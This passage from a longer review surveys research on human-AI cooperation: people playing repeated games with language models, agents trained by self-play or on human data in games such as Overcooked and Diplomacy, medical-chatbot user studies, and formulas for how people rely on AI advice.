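Karpus and colleagues' participants played only once, and Dvorak and colleagues' participants got no results between games, so neither group could learn how the machine played. Anwar and Georgalos ran a laboratory experiment in which people could learn this. Most of the 234 participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, and knew they were playing against an AI. Two players who cooperated earned 30 points each, and two who defected earned 17 each. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. Everyone played seven such games.

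| Partner and communication | Participants | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single conversation before each game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. People who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with a person. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos report that Niszczota and colleagues (2025) also found that communication increases cooperation with language models, in games that people play only once.

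In this experiment, a selfish person who understood how the AI played would cooperate with it, so people did not have to care about the AI to cooperate. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of games, and its later moves mostly fitted *tit-for-tat*, a strategy of copying the other player's previous move. Against a tit-for-tat player, someone who always cooperates earns 30 points a round, or 150 over an average game of five rounds. Someone who always defects earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total. In the single trust game, by contrast, a selfish second player would take all the points.

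Conversation may have helped because the AI could explain how it would play. Experience seems to have helped too. In the group without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. But no group played against people without chat, so the experiment can't show whether people who couldn't chat would have trusted a human any more than an AI.

The comparisons between groups have other weaknesses. The two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, so differences between the students could have affected both the apparent benefit of conversation and the gap between human and AI partners. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round but only 40 seconds with a person, because the AI took time to reply. GPT-5.2 also cooperated more reliably than people did, so participants may have been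 responding to its behaviour rather than to its being a machine.

For the same reason, the experiment shows little about how people would treat a machine that betrayed them. With chat before every round, 40% of participants appeared to play tit-for-tat against a person, and none appeared to against the AI. Unconditional cooperation appeared to be more common with the AI, at 40% of participants compared with 15% with a person. But the two strategies look identical until someone defects, and only 16% of the rounds played with the AI came after a defection. Players who threatened to punish a defection followed through only about half the time, though this figure includes the AI's threats as well as people's.

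### Groups and competitors

People may care less that a player is a machine when it is one of several players. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 participants in groups of three people and one bot. They told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was human. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players.

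Calling the bot an AI made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect on average contributions of more than 5 tokens. Participants mostly responded to how much the group had given in the previous round. They saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had contributed. They also had little opportunity to punish it for being a machine, because each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to every player, and only a third of the benefit to others went to the bot. The label might matter more if participants could see what the bot gave.

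Concern for the other player should also matter less in competitive games. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had people play a repeated competitive game against one another in one experiment and against learning algorithms in another. They found no significant difference in how many points people won, and only a trend toward more sophisticated reasoning about the algorithms.

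*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 162 studies in which people interacted with human and machine partners that performed equally well. People were less helpful to machines and less morally engaged with them, but they generally trusted them about as much as they trusted people and did equally well on shared tasks. This suggests that weaker concern for machines is more general than distrust of them. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, so most of the language-model experiments described here are too recent to be included.

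### Disclosure and deception

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues lied to some participants about whether they were playing against a bot. Otherwise, everyone who played against a bot would have known it, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of how the bot played from the effect of knowing it was a bot.

An experiment that relies on deception works only if participants believe what they are told. In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, 44 of the 236 participants said they had doubted the description of their group. Excluding them did not change the main results, but such doubts can hide a real effect. If a fifth of participants ignored the label and everyone else gave 10 tokens less to a group with an AI in it, the average difference would be 8 tokens.

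Researchers can also leave people unsure whether they are playing a machine. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, told 195 participants that their partner would be either a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played against GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. They played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and ten of a coordination game in which the players wanted to choose the same option but preferred different ones. In earlier tests, GPT-4 had kept choosing its preferred option in the coordination game and had never cooperated again in the Prisoner's Dilemma after a partner defected once.

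For some participants, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In the coordination game, these participants matched its choice more often and earned more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores did not change significantly. Participants whose partner made predictions were also more likely to think they had been playing with a person. The experiment shows that the outcome depends on how the machine plays, but nobody had a human partner, so we can't tell whether people would have played differently with one.

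People who are unsure whether their partner is a machine may assume it is a person. Dvorak and colleagues scored participants' decisions by how much they contributed to the players' payoffs. The average score was 0.71 when participants knew that a person had made their partner's decision, and 0.63 when they knew that the partner had delegated it to ChatGPT. Other participants knew only that their partner could delegate, not whether they had. People delegated 41% of decisions in this condition, so participants who took this into account might have averaged about 0.68. Their actual average was 0.71, the same as with a known human, even though they expected others to delegate.

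Data from games between people may be a good starting point for a machine that people might mistake for a person, provided the machine also plays like one. If users know they are dealing with a machine, the engineer needs data from people who knew that too. An experiment that hides from participants that they are playing a machine would remove the reaction the engineer needs to predict.

Experiments can measure how people react to a machine without deceiving participants, but their design can also influence the reaction. Dvorak and colleagues asked many participants for two decisions, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, and used the one that matched their actual partner. Seeing both questions together may have encouraged people to give different answers. The description of the machine could also matter. Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI was being developed to be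 sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions the way people are, and a colder description might have led participants to exploit it even more.

An experiment could separate the three causes by asking participants what they expected the machine to do, making it play like a person, and varying whether anyone received its winnings. Karpus and colleagues did the first two. Among Americans who expected their partner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI. In Japan, the figures were 73% and 70%. Varying who received the AI's winnings would show whether the Americans were indifferent to machines in particular or to any partner whose losses hurt nobody.

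## Do AI systems built with data on people work better with them?

Researchers can test whether a designer needs a human model by building one AI system with it and another without it, then pairing each with real people. Most such experiments use games in which the machine and the person share a goal. The system without a human model usually learns through *self-play*, in which it plays with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but it often produces poor partners for people.

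### Why self-play can fail in cooperation

Suppose a machine and a person keep meeting in a narrow corridor. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise they collide and each scores 0.

| | Person keeps left | Person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Machine keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Machine keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Keeping left and keeping right are equally good conventions, and both are Nash equilibria. During self-play, the copies settle on whichever side they happen to match on first. If that is the left but people keep right, the machine scores 1 at every meeting with its copy and 0 at every meeting with a person. More training won't help, because its training score is already perfect.

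Self-play avoids this problem in two-player zero-sum games, where a minimax strategy guarantees a minimum expected score against any opponent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between competition and cooperation with two small games. In the competitive game, a machine that plans for a perfect opponent would score 3 points against one, but it scores 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, a machine that plans for a perfect partner would score 8 points with one, but the person's mistake leaves both players with 1.

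Agents trained together can develop conventions much stranger than keeping left. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand.

### Training with a cloned human

Carroll and colleagues compared the two kinds of system in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, and both earn 20 points per soup. The researchers designed five kitchens, including some where the cooks easily collide and others where they have to divide up the work.

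They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They trained a neural network on one half to predict a player's next move from the state of the kitchen, a method called *behaviour cloning*, and used this clone as their human model. They trained a second clone on the other half to stand in for a person in simulated tests.

One agent learned to score as many points as possible with the first clone as its partner. The researchers compared it with a self-play agent and an agent from a population that had trained together. Both did extremely well with partners like themselves, but their scores fell sharply when they cooked with the stand-in, and they struggled to match a plain copy of the human clone. The agent trained with the clone did much better.

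Then 60 people each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the self-play agents usually moved in only one direction and kept colliding with their partner until the partner gave way, which people could learn to do but the stand-in could not.

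A slightly wrong human model can also do harm. The researchers built a program that planned its moves by predicting its partner's. It did well when its human model was the same stand-in it was playing with. When its human model was the other clone, it got stuck in loops, although both clones were built from games in the same kitchens. People also change their behaviour in response to a machine, so Azaria suggests running the finished machine with new people, updating the human model from the results and repeating the process.

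Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A clone plays more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one might prepare an agent for more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because the population-trained agent should then have been robust too, and it wasn't. But they conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance without human data.

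### Varied partners instead of human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed that training with varied artificial partners could prepare an agent to work with people, without using human data. In their method, *fictitious co-play*, they first trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that each could develop its own conventions. They saved three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. This gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96. The partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

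In the study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent made the most deliveries on average, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a human clone. The agent trained with a human clone still did better than the self-play agent, as Carroll and colleagues had found.

The comparison was a limited test of human data, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data for the clone, about a third of what Carroll and colleagues had used. A clone trained on thousands of games might have been a better partner. But the result shows that a designer with little human data can do better by generating variety.

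The corridor shows why this works. Suppose the machine has trained with partners who keep left and partners who keep right. It can learn to pick a side at random at the first meeting and afterwards copy whatever the person did last. Over ten meetings with someone who always keeps right, it scores 9.5 on average. A machine with data on people would score 10, and one that had only learned to keep left would score 0. The data is worth half a point. (If the person also copies, the two can swap sides forever, so a good partner sometimes has to lead.)

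Differences in skill mattered as well as differences in convention. When the researchers left out the partly trained versions of the partners, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. Beginners hesitate and stand still, which a fully trained self-play agent seldom does, so an agent trained only with experts is unprepared for beginners.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner. The participants followed several conventions, so an agent that had learned only the most common one would have worked poorly with some of them.

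### Where variety falls short

Training with varied partners helps only if the machine can recognize a person's convention in time to use it. If a task involves 100 choices like the one in the corridor, and each comes up only once, the machine has no earlier choice to copy. It will match people about half the time, while a machine with data on their habits could match them every time. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large set of partners.

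The partners in fictitious co-play are also all trained to get the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with orders for both onion and tomato soup. A person who dislikes onions fills the pot with tomatoes, but the fictitious co-play agent adds onions anyway, which ruins the soup. Partners trained only for score, however varied, would not have prepared the agent for this person. The designer has to know, or at least guess, that some people want something else.

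### Diplomacy without human data

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Only one can win, but attacks usually need support from another player's units, and an order to support a move works only if it matches that move exactly. In the *no-press* version the players cannot talk, so they must guess one another's plans from their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It easily beat top human players in a zero-sum, two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, DORA and an earlier agent built from human games each seemed to play well among copies of itself and badly among copies of the other. An agent as good as its opponents would score 14.3% on average. DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of the earlier agent, which scored only 1.1% against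 six copies of DORA.

The researchers then trained DORA a second time from a different random starting point. One copy from either run scored between 3% and 8% against six from the other. The two versions had learned by the same method and still could not work together, so DORA's trouble with human-like players was probably not just due to those players being weak or erratic.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

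A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined self-play with human data. They first trained a network to imitate human games. During self-play and planning, each simulated player then maximized

average value − λ × (KL divergence from the imitation network's policy)

The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for departing from human play. If the value of each action is fixed, the best policy under this rule is

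P(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(value of a / λ)

where h(a) is the probability that the imitation network gives to action a. This is noisy rationality with β = 1/λ, weighted by how often people choose each action.

Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. If the two are equally valuable, the agent also chooses A 90% of the time, whatever λ is. The penalty therefore makes the agent follow people in the cases where self-play would choose arbitrarily. If B is worth 0.1 more than A, the agent chooses B 23% of the time when λ is 0.1, and more than 99.9% of the time when λ is 0.01. A small λ thus lets the agent abandon a human habit when it has found something clearly better.

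The researchers' agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as having a range of λ values, some of them high, and uses a low one for its own moves. It therefore predicts fairly human play from others and responds with stronger moves. The researchers entered two versions of it, along with two other agents, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Every game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent.

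| Agent | Use of human games | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained against clones of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

BRBot is the Diplomacy counterpart of the agent that Carroll and colleagues trained with a clone. Each agent played only 50 games, so the gap between BRBot and Diplodocus could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between Diplodocus and DORA. DORA, which trained only by self-play, still scored close to the 14.3% of an average player.

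Starting from human data was not enough without the penalty. Another agent first learned to imitate human players and then trained by ordinary self-play. Its moves became less like theirs as it trained, and it did far worse than Diplodocus against human-like opponents. Diplodocus still used unfamiliar strategies despite the penalty. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls that it played Germany, traditionally an army-based power, mainly as a naval one. He adopted some of its ideas in his own play.

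### Cicero

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn. Bakhtin and colleagues had pointed out that an agent trained from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Meta's agent Cicero, which learned from 125,261 human games, about 40,000 of which included messages.

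Cicero first predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversation. Meta AI explains that a planning algorithm then looks for better moves for every player that stay close to the original predictions. Cicero picks its own move from the result, and a language model writes messages that fit the plan. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical or reveal too much. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

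That result doesn't establish how much the human-like conversation contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports 24 further games, of which Cicero won 20. But Cicero filled three to five of the seven seats in each game, so average players in those seats would have won roughly half. People who knew that a machine was playing could usually identify it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) summarizes this research as showing that Cicero succeeded mainly through strategy, not communication. Cicero needed some command of human language to negotiate at all, but its negotiating skill may not be why it won.

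### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10^17 different kitchens. Their agent trained only by self-play, without varied partners or human data. They tested it with 80 people in two kitchens that were not used in training.

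The new agent scored higher than a fictitious co-play agent trained in those kitchens, but lower than E3T, which also trained there and learned to predict its partner's actions while playing with a partly random partner. But people rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues think that getting out of people's way sometimes lowered its score. Self-play in a single kitchen rewards memorizing routes, which doesn't help when the kitchen changes every game.

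Training in varied kitchens doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a task in which two agents had to meet at one of two places. An agent trained by Jha and colleagues' method coped with new locations but did worse with unfamiliar artificial partners. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the surroundings, and also trained their agent to predict what would happen next. In a test with 73 people in the same two kitchens, their agent scored higher than five earlier kinds of agent, including Jha and colleagues'.

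Other recent methods reach similar results in different ways. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train an agent in virtual variants of a task where certain situations are off limits, and report strong results with people. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that works out which type of partner it has and adapts during the game. The agent did well with unfamiliar people, but the paper claims this only for partners whose strategies resemble those the agent has learned.

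*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) turns a language model's reasoning into a tree of readable rules for an agent that plays a cooking game with a person. When a soup is ready and the rules predict that the person will deliver it, the agent starts on the next pot instead of going for the same soup. With human partners, the full system had the highest average score in all five kitchens, ahead of two reduced versions, one of which made no predictions about the partner. A human model therefore helped here even though nobody built it from recorded games, but the language model had already learned from a great deal of human writing.

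A language model can also agree on a convention with people by talking to them, much as conversation raised cooperation in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. If there is time to say "I'll keep right", the model doesn't need to know in advance which side people prefer.

### Which tasks still need human data

For short tasks like *Overcooked*, where both partners are working toward the same known score and can see each other's moves, designers no longer need recordings of people to train a good AI partner. We don't yet know whether recordings would improve the best agents, because neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared their agents with one trained on human games. Strouse and colleagues suggested combining varied training partners with agents that imitate people, which may well work better than either alone.

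Hanabi is harder because a hint can mean almost anything the players agree on. Self-play agents score an average of 24.6 out of 25 with copies of themselves, but often do badly with anyone else. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built artificial partners from about 147,000 human games, using a penalty like the one in Diplodocus. They tested methods with and without human data, as well as the language model DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that current methods have significant difficulty working with human-like partners. Stronger language models have come out since. The recorded players all came from one website and shared a written set of conventions, so an agent might do well with these partners and still confuse people who don't use those conventions.

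A large amount of data doesn't guarantee a good model of people either. In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to imitate more than 7,900 hours of human play in a team combat game. People often fought alongside teammates, but the agent mostly played alone. The researchers did not pair this proof-of-concept agent with people, but a designer who used it in place of human teammates to train an AI partner would have prepared that partner for people who mostly play alone.

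Designers who train AI systems without human data still need to test them with people. In Jha and colleagues' study, E3T would have looked better on score alone, but only the participants could report which agent was frustrating to work with.

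## What do user studies show about people working with AI?

In the cooking games, the AI can see the whole kitchen and every move its partner makes. A person who asks a chatbot for advice has to describe the situation in words and then decide what to do with the reply. Researchers in human-computer interaction measure what people tell a system, what they take from its answer and when they rely on it. Grading an AI's answers to complete written questions doesn't measure any of these.

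### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports both kinds of test on the same problems. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best response to each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

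The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service site. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a response and named the conditions that had led them to it. Each did this for up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

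| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participants who then named one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but people using them did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. That puts the control group's success rate somewhat under 50%. Participants with a model chose the best response less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. The models alone chose it only 56.3% of the time, so even someone who always followed their advice would often have chosen wrongly.

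### Where the right answers disappeared

The models' scores fell by 18 to 32 percentage points when people described the scenarios in their own words. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

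In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model recommended emergency care to the one who added that the headache had started suddenly, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache began. The models also made mistakes that had little to do with the user, such as recommending both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

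Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant went on to name one in at most about half of conversations. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation and participants listed 1.33. Of the models' suggestions, 34% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions participants listed, so participants did little better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

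The scoring makes this loss look somewhat larger than it was. Participants only had to name one relevant condition, so they could have scored 66 to 73% by copying everything the model suggested. But copying a list would not have helped them choose between self-care and an ambulance, and people with a model did no better than the control group on that choice either.

In a model based on this study, the chance that a user ends up with the right answer is roughly the chance that the conversation produces it multiplied by the chance that the user keeps it. Suppose a better chatbot asked all the right questions and mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time, but users still kept only half of its good suggestions. They would name a relevant condition a little under half the time, about as often as the control group did without a chatbot.

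### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, and found that each model's score was largely uncorrelated with the results of the people who had used it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

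The researchers also tried a *user simulator*, a language model that plays a human user. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the best response 57.3% of the time. Their choices also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the best response either every time or never.

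The simulator scored too high, and it also barely predicted which scenarios give people trouble. In scenarios where the simulated patients' accuracy in choosing a response was 10 points higher than in others, real participants' accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' accuracy had no relationship to the real participants' accuracy. The researchers tested only one simulator with one set of instructions, so a better simulator might predict this better.

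### Newer models and more expert users

The participants used these models in the autumn of 2024, and today's are far more capable. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with current models and members of the public. Several newer studies that test models without human users suggest that knowing medicine and running a consultation are still separate skills.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first, unorganized account and a case that someone can assess. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In an old study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper therefore checks whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice. *PSEBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reports of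 patient-safety incidents. Both models classified complete reports accurately but behaved inconsistently when they had to interact, for example to obtain missing information.

Some errors still come from the model itself. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), when Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written cases to the consumer tool ChatGPT Health, it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home. In a 2026 poll, 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

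People with medical training may get more from the same kind of tool. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model and none of the others got it right. Students know which findings to report, and can perhaps recognize a good suggestion. But Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

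### A model of reliance

*Reliance* is how often a person accepts an AI system's advice, counted separately for right and wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that relates reliance to the accuracy of the person and the AI together. The formula applies to questions with two possible answers, when the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. The person forms her own view first, keeps it if the AI agrees, and otherwise decides whether to switch.

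pair's accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − w) + (1 − h) × a × r

Here h is the person's own accuracy and a is the AI's. When the two disagree, she accepts right advice with probability r and wrong advice with probability w. The first term covers cases where both are right. In the second, she is right and rejects the AI's mistake, and in the third, she is wrong and accepts its correction.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 60% of the time. She accepts 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. Then

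0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.252 = 0.822

The AI has raised her accuracy from 60% to 82%, but it would have scored 90% without her. The table shows what happens when one of the four numbers improves and the others stay the same.

| What improves | Starting value | Pair's accuracy after a 10-point improvement | Pair's accuracy if this were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
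| AI's accuracy | 90% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Person's own accuracy | 60% | 85.4% | 95.0% |
| Right advice accepted | 70% | 85.8% | 93.0% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 82.8% | 85.2% |

Per point gained, the AI's accuracy matters most, but it can rise by only 10 points. Training the person to do the task herself could help the most, though it may take years. If neither can get better at the task, whether she accepts right advice matters six times as much as whether she accepts wrong advice, because she is wrong and the AI right in 36% of cases, while the reverse happens in only 6%.

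The person and the AI together do better than the AI alone only if she catches its mistakes more often than she rejects its correct answers. Here she catches mistakes in 3% of cases and rejects correct answers in 10.8%. She would have to accept about 92% of the AI's correct advice before her involvement improved the results. As in the off-switch game, this can change when some errors do more harm than others. If one wrong diagnosis from the AI could kill a patient, it might be worth keeping her involved even if she accepted only 82% of its correct advice.

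The ranking also depends on who is better at the task. If she is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, she is right in most of their disagreements (24% of all cases, against 14% for the AI), so accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice.

### Measured reliance

The acceptance rates in the example are invented. Berger and colleagues estimated real rates from ten data sets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they mostly kept their first answer, accepting right advice in 34% of cases and wrong advice in 20%. With these rates and the same accuracies as before, the pair in the example would score only 71%.

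A designer could change the procedure instead of the person. Berger and colleagues propose having the person and the AI answer separately, with a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaking any tie. They calculated from the recorded decisions that this would score higher than ordinary advice in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. In the example, it would score 79%, which is higher than a pair with the measured acceptance rates but lower than the AI alone. It would also need the second person in 42% of cases.

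A modeller needs both acceptance rates because the pair's accuracy does not reveal them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that the same gain can come from accepting right advice more often or from telling right and wrong advice apart better. In the example, someone who rejected all wrong advice and accepted 62% of right advice would also score 82% with the AI. If a software update cut the AI's accuracy to 60%, that person's pair would drop to 75% and the original pair to 65%, a difference that a modeller could not predict from the 82% alone.

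Acceptance rates alone are also not enough to predict a team's score, because the score depends on the person's own skill. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who always accept the AI's answer when it is right and solve the problem themselves when it is wrong. Avery's team scores 82% and Blake's 55%, because Blake is worse at the problems the AI gets wrong.

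*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that a person and an AI together did better than either alone on every task, but adding explanations to a display of the AI's confidence did not improve their results. Designers often hope that explanations will help people tell good advice from bad, but in this study they made people rely more on the AI's recommendations even when it was wrong.

### When the combination beats both

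*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects with *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

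The result depended strongly on which of the two was better alone. When the person was, the combination usually beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was, adding a person usually made things worse (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same AI accuracy and the same interface for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
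| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The reliance formula supports this if we assume that the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent. Under that assumption, people would have settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI correctly for birds but only 60% for hotel reviews, where always following the AI would have settled 69% correctly. So a modeller should not apply an acceptance rate from one task to another without checking how good people are at the new one.

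Combinations of people and AI also did worse on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27) than on tasks where people create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave each side the parts of the task it was better at, so the review provides little evidence about how well that division of labour works.

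In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a second review in *AutoAnalysis*, covering only generative AI and almost entirely different studies, and found much the same pattern as in 2024. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The original data had given some sign that newer AI might change this pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss on that second comparison.

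AI agents carried out most of the second review, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The review also left out preprints, so the newest models are probably underrepresented. Results were better in experiments where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

Results varied enormously between the experiments behind both averages, and study design may account for part of that variation. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions in which participants never learned whether their answers were right. When the AI explained its answers and participants got no feedback, people working with the AI did clearly worse than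 the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though that estimate is uncertain and no experiment had varied the feedback to test its effect. Reliance measured in a single session may therefore be a poor guide to everyday use.

### Believed and measured speed

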